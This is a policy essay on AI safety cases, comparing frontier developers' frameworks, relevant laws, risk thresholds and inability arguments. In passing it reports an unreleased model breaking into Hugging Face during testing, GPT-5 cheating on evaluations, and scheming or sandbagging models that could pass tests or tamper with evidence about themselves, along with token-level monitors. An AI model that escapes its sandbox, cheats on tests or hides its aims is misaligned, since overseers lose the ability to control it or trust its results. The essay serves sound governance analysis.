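OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires something similar to a safety case, though it does not use the term. The framework has two grades of threshold, High and Critical. Before OpenAI deploys a model at the High level, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff explain in a Safeguards Report why they think the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI notes in a footnote that its reports parallel Anthropic's.

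The report should list the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment and match each one with safeguards. It should also detail how well those safeguards work, assess the residual risk and state any notable limitations. OpenAI provides a set of "potential claims". A report might claim that malicious users cannot get dangerous help because the model's refusals withstand jailbreaks, that monitors will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. It might also claim that a misaligned model cannot carry out harmful tasks by itself, or that human and AI overseers would stop it.

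A report that did all this well would contain most of a safety case. The weakest part is the list of routes to harm. OpenAI's framework requires the company to "identify" plausible routes but, unlike Anthropic's 2025 policy, doesn't require an argument that the list is complete. In the earlier miniature example, the missing route was an attacker who posed as a trusted customer.

Part of the framework is also badly drafted. The requirements for a High cybersecurity model include safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. But the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, mentions models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" an ability to act independently for long periods. This inconsistency probably caused the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, in which OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only to models with both abilities.

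OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no standard for a Safeguards Report to meet at the Critical level. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards. The company wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

Astra reached that point first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the preliminary evidence for this on 18 August 2026. By then, another unreleased model had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI would rewrite the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Most of the framework dated from December 2023.

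OpenAI's immediate response was to introduce a specific control, a set of classifiers that sample every token (a small piece of text) a model processes and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. According to Constantin, this adds roughly 20 percent to computing costs. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for all models at or above the level of one called Sol. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule requiring monitoring would have applied despite that mistake, but people who underestimated the model might well have repeated the mistake in a safety argument.

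On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI made this designation, its most serious so far, under a framework it had already said was out of date. The post, which is separate from the framework, also set out the stronger safeguards that the designation required.

Later that month, OpenAI used the term "safety case", which it had previously avoided. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI adopted this as a rule, it would require the argument earlier than Google DeepMind, which exempts further development, and would require it whether or not a model had crossed a threshold. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north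 star" and offers only initial guidelines, on technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. It says it is working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted in November, described how the company protects models during research, internal use and public release. The rewritten Preparedness Framework does not seem to have been published yet, so the April 2025 version still appears to be current as of early December 2026.

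OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a wider scope than its *Preparedness Framework* in two ways. It covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also commits OpenAI to documenting "a justification" for accepting the risks of any covered model it deploys, including models below the higher risk tiers. The framework gives few details of what this justification must contain, so it could be much less detailed than a good Safeguards Report.

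### The other developers

METR's December 2025 survey covers nine more companies: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, so it predates the 2026 rewrites. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, so the other three companies had no threshold to attach an argument to. Many frameworks also set conditions for halting a release, but these conditions don't explain why a company's safeguards would allow it to continue.

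*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined the same number of frameworks in much more detail, scoring each against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria fell into four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, what it does about them, and how it governs the process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, with a median of about 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

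These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short document would score low. The low ceiling is harder to dismiss, because some of what other industries consider normal was missing from every framework. One of the most common omissions was a numerical statement of how much risk the company would tolerate, which any argument that the risk is acceptable would seem to need.

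### What the law requires

Laws could close some of these gaps by requiring every developer to make the argument, but so far only the EU's rules come near to doing so. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta declined.

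A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice has to adopt a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each covered model. The report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this wording closely. The Code's main weakness is that outsiders may see little of the justification, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

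California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they set thresholds, apply safeguards and review whether those safeguards are adequate before deploying a model. When they release a model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. A company can meet these requirements by describing its process and results accurately, without arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

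New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further by banning developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer would have needed some argument, at least for its lawyers, that the risk from its model was reasonable. Before signing the bill that December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

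Companies can also choose which of their promises go into the document that the law covers. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a compliance framework separate from their voluntary one, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's apparent decision to keep a single document. This matters in California, where the law requires a company to follow its published framework. OpenAI now designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under that law, but the requirement for a Safeguards Report is in the *Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI released a High model without a Safeguards Report, it would break its own policy but perhaps not the law. A regulator might disagree, since OpenAI also states that the two documents together describe its practices.

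| Document | When the argument is due | What the developer has to show | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | At each of four thresholds (a recommendation); in Risk Reports every three to six months (a commitment) | A "strong argument" against catastrophic harm; in Risk Reports, its reasoning about the remaining risk | The public, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind, framework of April 2026 | At a critical level, before external deployment and some high-risk internal uses | An "assessable argument" that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level | An internal governance body |
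| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Before deployment at High; also during development at Critical | That safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Internal advisers and leaders; the public gets a summary |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | When it deploys any covered model | "A justification" for accepting the risks, and when it would stop holding | Internal decision-makers; the public gets some details |
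| EU Code of Practice | When a company puts a covered model on the EU market | A detailed justification that systemic risks are acceptable | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| California, SB 53 | No argument due; a framework, and a report at each release | How the company manages catastrophic risk, and what its assessments found | The public |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |

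### Who has published an argument

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing the argument that its policy calls for. It published its Sabotage Risk Report before it believed it was required to make an affirmative case, and released its first Risk Report later the same month, under the new policy. Anthropic also commits to disclosing that a redaction exists wherever it makes one in the public version of a Risk Report, so readers know where something is missing.

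Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case once a model has reached a critical level and the company has to show that its safeguards are adequate. The company has published a safety case on scheming, which outside reviewers examined, but the framework did not require it because it was an inability argument. Google DeepMind does not promise to publish the safety cases that the framework requires. It aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and it may share information with other organisations.

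OpenAI publishes the results of its work under the *Preparedness Framework* in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 70 pages on subjects such as jailbreaks, alignment and monitoring before its chapter on preparedness. The Safeguards Report goes to an internal advisory group. For models above the High threshold, OpenAI promises the public "information about safeguards", which it may redact or summarise. Readers can learn from the system card what OpenAI tested and which safeguards it chose, but the company has not promised to publish its full reasoning for considering them sufficient.

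## How much safety the argument must show

A company can show that its safeguards are sufficient only if someone has said how much risk may remain. Most frameworks describe this limit in words rather than numbers. Google DeepMind asks for an "acceptable level" of risk, OpenAI asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it, and Anthropic asks for an argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind adds that its assessments will often be partly subjective and should balance safety with innovation.

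*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, objects that requiring risk to be sufficiently minimised doesn't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs, because any developer should do that at any level of danger. A test worded this way is hard to fail, and the word "acceptable" has the same problem.

Anthropic's wording is more specific because "more likely" requires a comparison, but the result depends on how the company measures the increase. A model that raises the yearly chance of an attack from one in a million to two in a million doubles it but adds almost no risk. Raising the chance from 5 percent to 5.5 percent increases it by only a tenth but adds 5,000 times as much risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends that companies state increases in absolute terms.

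### Risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues also want companies to experiment with risk thresholds. A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given size, whereas a capability threshold describes what a model can do. Older industries use risk thresholds routinely. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from one plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

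A company can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk from a finished model and comparing it with the limit. It can also use one to decide where a capability threshold should go. Here is how that might work, with invented figures:

1. The company chooses a tolerable risk, say a 0.1 percent chance per year of a catastrophic biological attack.
2. It builds a risk model, which traces the routes from a model's abilities to the harm. Suppose it concludes that ten groups a year will try to carry out such an attack.
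3. It works out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to pass the limit. With ten attempts a year, each group's chance of success must stay below about 1 in 10,000, so the capability threshold belongs at the point where a model would raise a group's chance to that level.

The answer depends heavily on the number of attempts, which a capability threshold leaves out. Karnofsky's threshold, described earlier, was a model that gives a malicious novice perhaps a 10 percent chance of success. A model just below it would keep the yearly risk under 0.1 percent only if such people tried less than once a century. The threshold may still be reasonable, but a company that adopts it either assumes that attempts are very rare or accepts a much higher risk. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is harder to assess because, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, it is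 unclear whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them.

Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a model could cause a disaster and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, since there may be few attackers or society may be well defended. They still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds only to inform decisions, because risk estimates are so unreliable.

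### The required reduction

Once a company has a figure for the inherent risk and another for the tolerable risk, simple arithmetic gives the standard that its safeguards must meet. Call the inherent risk R₀ and the tolerable risk R∗. The safeguards may let through at most the fraction R∗/R₀, so the share of the risk they must remove is:

required reduction = 1 − R∗/R₀

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model without safeguards would create a 2 percent chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and that the company tolerates 0.1 percent. Safeguards must then reduce the risk by 1 − 0.1/2, or 95 percent, so that at most one in twenty attacks that would have succeeded without them still succeeds. If the inherent risk is at or below 0.1 percent, the model needs no safeguards against this harm, and the company can make an inability argument instead.

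The formula is very sensitive to the inherent risk, which is the harder number to estimate. If the company has overestimated that risk tenfold and the true figure is 0.2 percent, safeguards need to remove only half of it. If the company has underestimated it tenfold and the true figure is 20 percent, safeguards must remove 99.5 percent. A filter that lets through one attack in twenty would be more than enough in the first case but ten times too weak in the second.

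The company might also be wrong about its safeguards. Suppose it has a good argument that they remove 95 percent of the risk, but there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is mistaken and the safeguards do nothing. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.1 percent plus 0.05 × 2 percent, or 0.195 percent, almost twice the limit. Even if the safeguards removed all the risk whenever the argument was right, the chance of a mistake would still leave a risk of 0.1 percent, which is the entire limit.

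A standard therefore has to specify a level of confidence as well as a level of risk. An anonymous expert quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* complains that safety cases often end in a yes-or-no claim such as "the system is sufficiently safe". The expert thinks such claims should come with a level of confidence, but that the right level is hard to determine.

### Why companies rarely publish the numbers

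Both numbers are hard to produce, because there have been few incidents from which to estimate the inherent risk and nobody understands well why AI models fail. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

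How much risk to tolerate is a value judgment, and older industries have not agreed on an answer. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The 0.1 percent in the example is far too high by these standards. British authorities consider even a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for an accident of that size in transporting dangerous substances.

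Embarrassment probably plays a part too. A company that tolerates a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people is accepting 1,000 expected deaths a year, and few companies would want to defend that figure in public or in court. But a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it has calculated it.

Publishing a limit would also shift companies' incentive from calling too much risk acceptable to underestimating the risk. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit chosen in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. The company could still push its estimate below the limit, and outsiders would find that hard to detect because the estimates are so uncertain. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, one person might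 estimate how much a model helps with getting the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and others how much it helps with growing, preparing and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to manipulate the total estimate.

None of the three leading companies' current frameworks states a tolerable probability of harm. OpenAI comes closest. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it reports that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The framework specifies how large a harm must be to count, but not how likely it must be for the company to refuse to release a model. Its risk tiers describe what a model can do, so they are closer to capability thresholds. Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to analyse the remaining absolute risk, but not to give a figure. Neither California's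 law nor the EU's Code of Practice appears to set a tolerable probability for companies. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should eventually set one, because regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide what risks the public should bear.

### Absolute and marginal standards

A company with a numerical risk limit would still have to decide which risk to compare with it. Under an absolute standard, the company counts all the risk from its own model, while under a marginal standard it counts only how much releasing the model would increase the risk that already exists.

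Anthropic moved away from a purely absolute standard in February 2026, and its explanation is the best case for a marginal standard. The public is exposed to the combined risk from every developer. If one careful company pauses while others continue with weak protections, those others set the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe even though that company had met its own standard. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

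The best argument for an absolute standard is that a company remains responsible for a harm even if somebody else would have caused it anyway. Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher whose doubts Pistillo discussed, compares this to three people who shoot someone at the same moment. All three committed murder, even though the victim would still have died if any one of them had not fired.

Another practical objection to the marginal standard is that every company can meet it at once. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and together create the 2 percent yearly risk from the earlier example. If any one company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another and the risk would remain 2 percent, so each company can truthfully argue that its marginal risk is close to zero. All five pass, although the total risk is twenty times the limit. If all five adopted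 safeguards that stopped the same 95 percent of attacks, the risk would fall to 0.1 percent, but the marginal standard gives none of them a reason to go first. The problem gets worse if companies also count models they expect rivals to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

An absolute limit for each company doesn't guarantee a low total either. If each of five models has an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance is almost 0.5 percent. American rocket launch regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A single limit for all AI companies would require a regulator or an agreement to divide the total among them.

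The marginal argument also works much better for misuse than for loss of control. Attackers choose among the available models, but a misaligned model that escapes human control adds a new danger regardless of the risk from rival models. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, and the total risk where AI creates a new one.

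Google DeepMind partly follows this division. When deciding whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough, it considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If they are as capable and have few protections, it expects its own model to add little risk. It does not list rivals' models among its considerations for deploying models that could accelerate AI research. For both kinds of model, however, it may judge its security against theft adequate if that security matches what other companies apply to comparable models. If every company reasoned this way, security across the industry could stay at its starting level.

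OpenAI has stricter rules for relaxing its safeguards. It may relax them if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must also find that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is mostly favorable to this clause, partly because it might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, but is skeptical that the company would keep them more protective than the rival's.

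Safeguards that are more protective than a careless rival's may still be weak. In the example with a 2 percent inherent risk, if the rival's safeguards stop half of all attacks, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 95 percent to stopping 51 percent and still be more protective. OpenAI could also bypass the clause. Its internal advisers consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever they decide whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions do not clearly apply to that decision. OpenAI could therefore judge its safeguards sufficient because a rival's are poor, without acknowledging this publicly.

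Anthropic demands the most explanation. It has to acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what others already pose. If it judges the absolute risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must also cover:

- how its models and protections compare with those of competitors
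- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or making more capable ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The company's board must also approve the report if marginal risk played a major part in the decision. These requirements don't limit the total risk, but readers would at least learn that the company considers it high. A marginal argument can show that releasing a model adds little risk, but unlike a safety case, it cannot show that the model is acceptably safe. A company that relies on a marginal argument should say so.

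Companies could prevent some of the drift by fixing the baseline in advance, as they already do in some capability thresholds. OpenAI asks whether a model helps novices make weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines don't change when a competitor releases a dangerous model. If companies also judged the remaining risk against those years, they could no longer justify one unprotected model by pointing to others.

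### Can anyone make a high-assurance case?

Greenblatt doubts that companies will meet a demanding absolute standard, the high-assurance safety case, in time. This is an auditable argument that a company's systems are very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Greenblatt suggests limiting that risk to about 0.25 percent over the company's lifetime. The systems in question would outperform top human experts at virtually any remote task. The estimate that Pistillo cited, a less than 20 percent chance of success, assumes that companies build such systems within four years.

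*Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* reports two main obstacles behind this estimate. The company would have to secure its weights against the most capable states, which is the top level of RAND's five-level security scale. The other obstacle is that a scheming model, which hides its aims, may pass every test.

Greenblatt's estimates show how large the second problem is. Greenblatt sees only about a 15 percent chance that the evidence would turn out very favourable, and even then the remaining chance that a model was scheming might be around 3 percent. If a scheming model would cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it, then by the formula above, other safeguards must remove 1 − 0.25/3, or about 92 percent, of that risk to reach 0.25 percent. This is a twelvefold reduction. Greenblatt sees perhaps a 40 percent chance that even a tenfold reduction through monitoring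 and restrictions would be infeasible at a cost a competitive company could bear.

Greenblatt also expects a company that cannot make the case to carry on regardless. A pause long enough to solve these problems could take years and would end the company's position at the frontier. Greenblatt does not think even a relatively responsible company should pause alone, since it could use its own models to reduce the danger from others. The resulting advice is to spend less effort arguing that models are safe and more gathering evidence that would convince people of the danger if there is any.

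Joshua Clymer, lead author of the paper that sorted safety arguments into four kinds, argues in an email quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* that companies can already give high assurance against misuse of current models for chemical and biological weapons. Clymer points out that skilled contractors spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's safeguards, and that the company can watch black markets for jailbreaks. For AI far beyond human ability, Clymer does not expect high assurance for at least five years, because developers cannot learn by trial and error when an error might be fatal.

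Clymer nevertheless thinks that developers could become more than 90 percent confident that such a system is safe, and perhaps more than 95 percent confident with a couple of years of careful research. They would start with a model they had good reason to trust on a limited range of tasks, including building a somewhat more capable model that is also safe. That model would build the next, and so on. People would not need to understand the final system, as long as each model in the chain had correctly evaluated its successor. Each step would have to be extremely reliable, because a chain of ten steps that are each 99 percent reliable is only about 90 percent reliable overall.

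Clymer and Greenblatt are discussing different standards, so they could both be right even though Clymer sounds much more optimistic. Being 90 percent confident that a system is safe leaves up to a 10 percent chance that it isn't, which is forty times Greenblatt's limit. At 95 percent confidence, the remaining chance is still twenty times the limit. If both are right, a company could have a carefully reasoned argument that still left a risk most people would find intolerable.

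Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, shares Greenblatt's doubts and thinks the field spends too much effort on scenarios in which companies or governments will accept very costly precautions. The article that collects these views favors government requirements for strong safety cases, but says there is too little political support for them and expresses doubt that the field should put more work into safety cases now. It says companies should still prepare to make safety cases, because this would make a later legal requirement more practical.

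Companies' published commitments in 2026 fall well short of high assurance. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for some dangers but does not guarantee that it will. For models that automate AI research, it recommends "very high evidentiary standards", because such models might have tampered with the evidence about themselves. It says this recommendation would likely mean security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, one below what Greenblatt thinks a high-assurance case for the most capable systems would need. None of the three companies' frameworks gives a percentage for how confident the company must be that its safety argument is right.

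Greenblatt's prediction that companies would not stop has held up less clearly. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment. Greenblatt thought competition would allow short delays such as two weeks, but postponing the largest run was potentially a bigger sacrifice. OpenAI did not say how much evidence it would need before starting that run.

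## Arguing that a model has not reached a threshold

Most of these standards apply to a developer only once it concludes that its model has reached a threshold. If it wrongly concludes that the model is still below the threshold, it never has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient, and reviewers get no chance to reject a weak argument. Under an if-then commitment, a developer therefore also needs to justify its conclusion that a model has not reached the threshold.

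Developers usually make an inability argument when they argue that a model has not reached a threshold. Clymer and colleagues expected this kind of argument to stop working first, and this has happened in a well-documented case with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, the company argued that the risk of its best model automating research was very low. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold.

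### The steps of an inability argument

In the earlier hypothetical example, a model reaches the threshold if four biology graduates could use it to make a pandemic virus. To argue that a model is below this threshold, the developer starts with a threat model, which describes how the harm would come about. The graduates would have to get through several stages, from design to release. Because they need to complete every stage, the developer only has to show that they couldn't complete one of them, even with the model's help. The argument fails if the graduates can get around that stage, for instance by hiring somebody who has already mastered it.

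The developer then tests the model on easier tasks that stand in for the stage, since a model that fails those would almost certainly fail the stage itself.

The next issue is elicitation, the effort to draw out everything the model can do. Suppose a model solves a task on 5 percent of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who tries twenty times has a 64 percent chance of at least one success. In some of its 2024 tests, Anthropic left out basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N sampling, in which the tester takes several answers and keeps the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers.

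A model might also do badly on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" on whether the results could be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back strategically, though it also turned up many cases of cheating by the model.

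Because a model can improve faster than a developer can prepare, some developers set an alert threshold below the capability threshold. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its alert threshold for cyberattacks, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. A model that passes the alert threshold has not necessarily reached the capability threshold, but the developer is expected to draw up a response plan while there is still time. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* contrasts this approach with Anthropic's broader assessments.

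Finally, the developer leaves a margin for progress after the tests, since users will find better tools and the next model may arrive before the next round of testing. Anthropic's first policy set this margin at a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the developer runs full tests at every fourfold increase, as in the 2024 version, a model known to be sixfold short of a threshold cannot reach it between rounds. But nobody could measure the gap that accurately, and in 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results.

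A model looks safer than it is when evaluators overlook a route to harm, make too little effort to elicit its capabilities, or leave too thin a safety margin. Easy tests err in the other direction, but once models start passing them, the tests can no longer show that a model is below the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

Once models get nearly everything on a test right, the test is saturated and can no longer show that a model lacks an ability. In *Wunan's Shortform* (November 2025), the LessWrong commenter Wunan passed on another person's complaint that all of Anthropic's AI research tests for Claude Opus 4.5 were close to saturation, and that the company had given very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI research. The difficulty extends beyond one company's tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty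 et al., 2026) reported that publicly released models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, shows what saturation does to the argument. The company's reasoning on automated research went roughly like this:

1. The danger comes from models that can fully automate research and development in important fields.
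2. AI research can serve as an early indicator for the other fields.
3. A model that cannot replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic cannot fully automate AI research.
4. Claude Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher.
5. So the risk is very low.

The tests gave line 4 little support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the model solved about 21 of 45 hard problems in a public coding benchmark, but reached or approached the maximum score on most tasks in an internal research set. On another internal set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided that only a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The designer of those tasks had chosen the cutoff by judgment, so exceeding it by 0.013 means little by itself, but the test could no longer rule out that equivalence.

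Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks). The three-month period was a margin for later progress. Anthropic reported that none of the staff thought the model met the threshold. They said it could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

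Five of the 16 respondents first gave answers other than "unlikely", as Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR, which reviewed this part of the Risk Report in May 2026, objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

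METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) treats the follow-up as a minor problem. METR saw only summaries of the conversations but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, and correcting mistakes in only one direction biases the result even if each conversation is fair. Some of the eleven people who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question.

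The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so a respondent who saw a 40 percent chance would have given the same answer as one who saw a 0.1 percent chance. Sixteen sincere answers of "unlikely" would have been consistent with a nearly even chance that the model was three months away from replacing a researcher. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 percent" or letting people enter any figure.

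The survey's wording may also have steered respondents. Anthropic told them that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model needed the next safety level. In the table with the most important question, Anthropic asked them for abilities that an entry-level researcher would have and "that we don't expect to see" in the model.

METR also doubted that staff could judge accurately, based on its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. This doesn't obviously favour Anthropic, because people in METR's trial tended to overestimate how much AI helped them, which would make a model look more capable than it was. Survey estimates of how much the model had raised people's productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent.

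METR also objected to the earlier lines. Anthropic had given no explicit argument for line 2, that AI research is an early indicator for fields such as weapons development or cybersecurity. METR thought the claim was probably true but wanted evidence comparing the fields. Line 1 had a more serious gap. If models did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people still chose the overall direction, research would not be fully automated, but it could still speed up enormously and create the same dangers. Line 3 still holds, but it shows only that a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace everyone, and such a model might still make everyone much faster.

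METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own test results and partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. An inability argument made before a release cannot draw on months of public use.

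### From replacing a researcher to doubling progress

The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 already covered part of the gap in line 1. Its threshold for automated research can be met either by replacing all the company's researchers or by a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. But the Risk Report contained only thin evidence about acceleration. Anthropic was tracking the pace of improvement with methods it called early-stage, and judged with low confidence that progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

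Anthropic then had to define "dramatic acceleration". In version 3.0, it described this as compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers found this ambiguous, so version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic meant the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity.

An example in the current policy helps show how much these two readings differ. Suppose that in a normal year, developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year. That is three triplings instead of one, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast.

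Researchers must speed up by even more than that, because they also need computing power for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) assumes that labour and experiments contribute about equally. On that assumption, a threefold gain in algorithmic progress takes a ninefold gain in labour, because the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in progress. Cotra puts the required gain in labour at four to nine times when the acceleration begins. Keeping up the faster pace might now take a gain of about ten times, because later improvements are harder to find.

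The median respondent in Anthropic's February survey estimated a productivity gain of 100 percent. If the threshold had meant doubled productivity, Anthropic would already have reached it by that estimate. The company had a good reason to reject that reading, since doubling one input doesn't double the output. It said it was clarifying what it had always meant, but the choice still put the threshold much further away.

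In July, version 3.4 changed the comparison. To meet the threshold, progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as in the fastest extended period it has seen without such help. Suppose an index of AI ability used to rise by ten points a year. Other sources of progress have since slowed, so the index would now rise by only five points without AI tools, but with them it rises by ten. AI has doubled progress, but the threshold isn't met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that in this case the trend may just be continuing, whereas the threshold is supposed to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. It acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

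### The August report and the November determination

Anthropic's second Risk Report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the July revision took effect. The report was published on 14 August, and Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, reported that the company was less confident in this rating because its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

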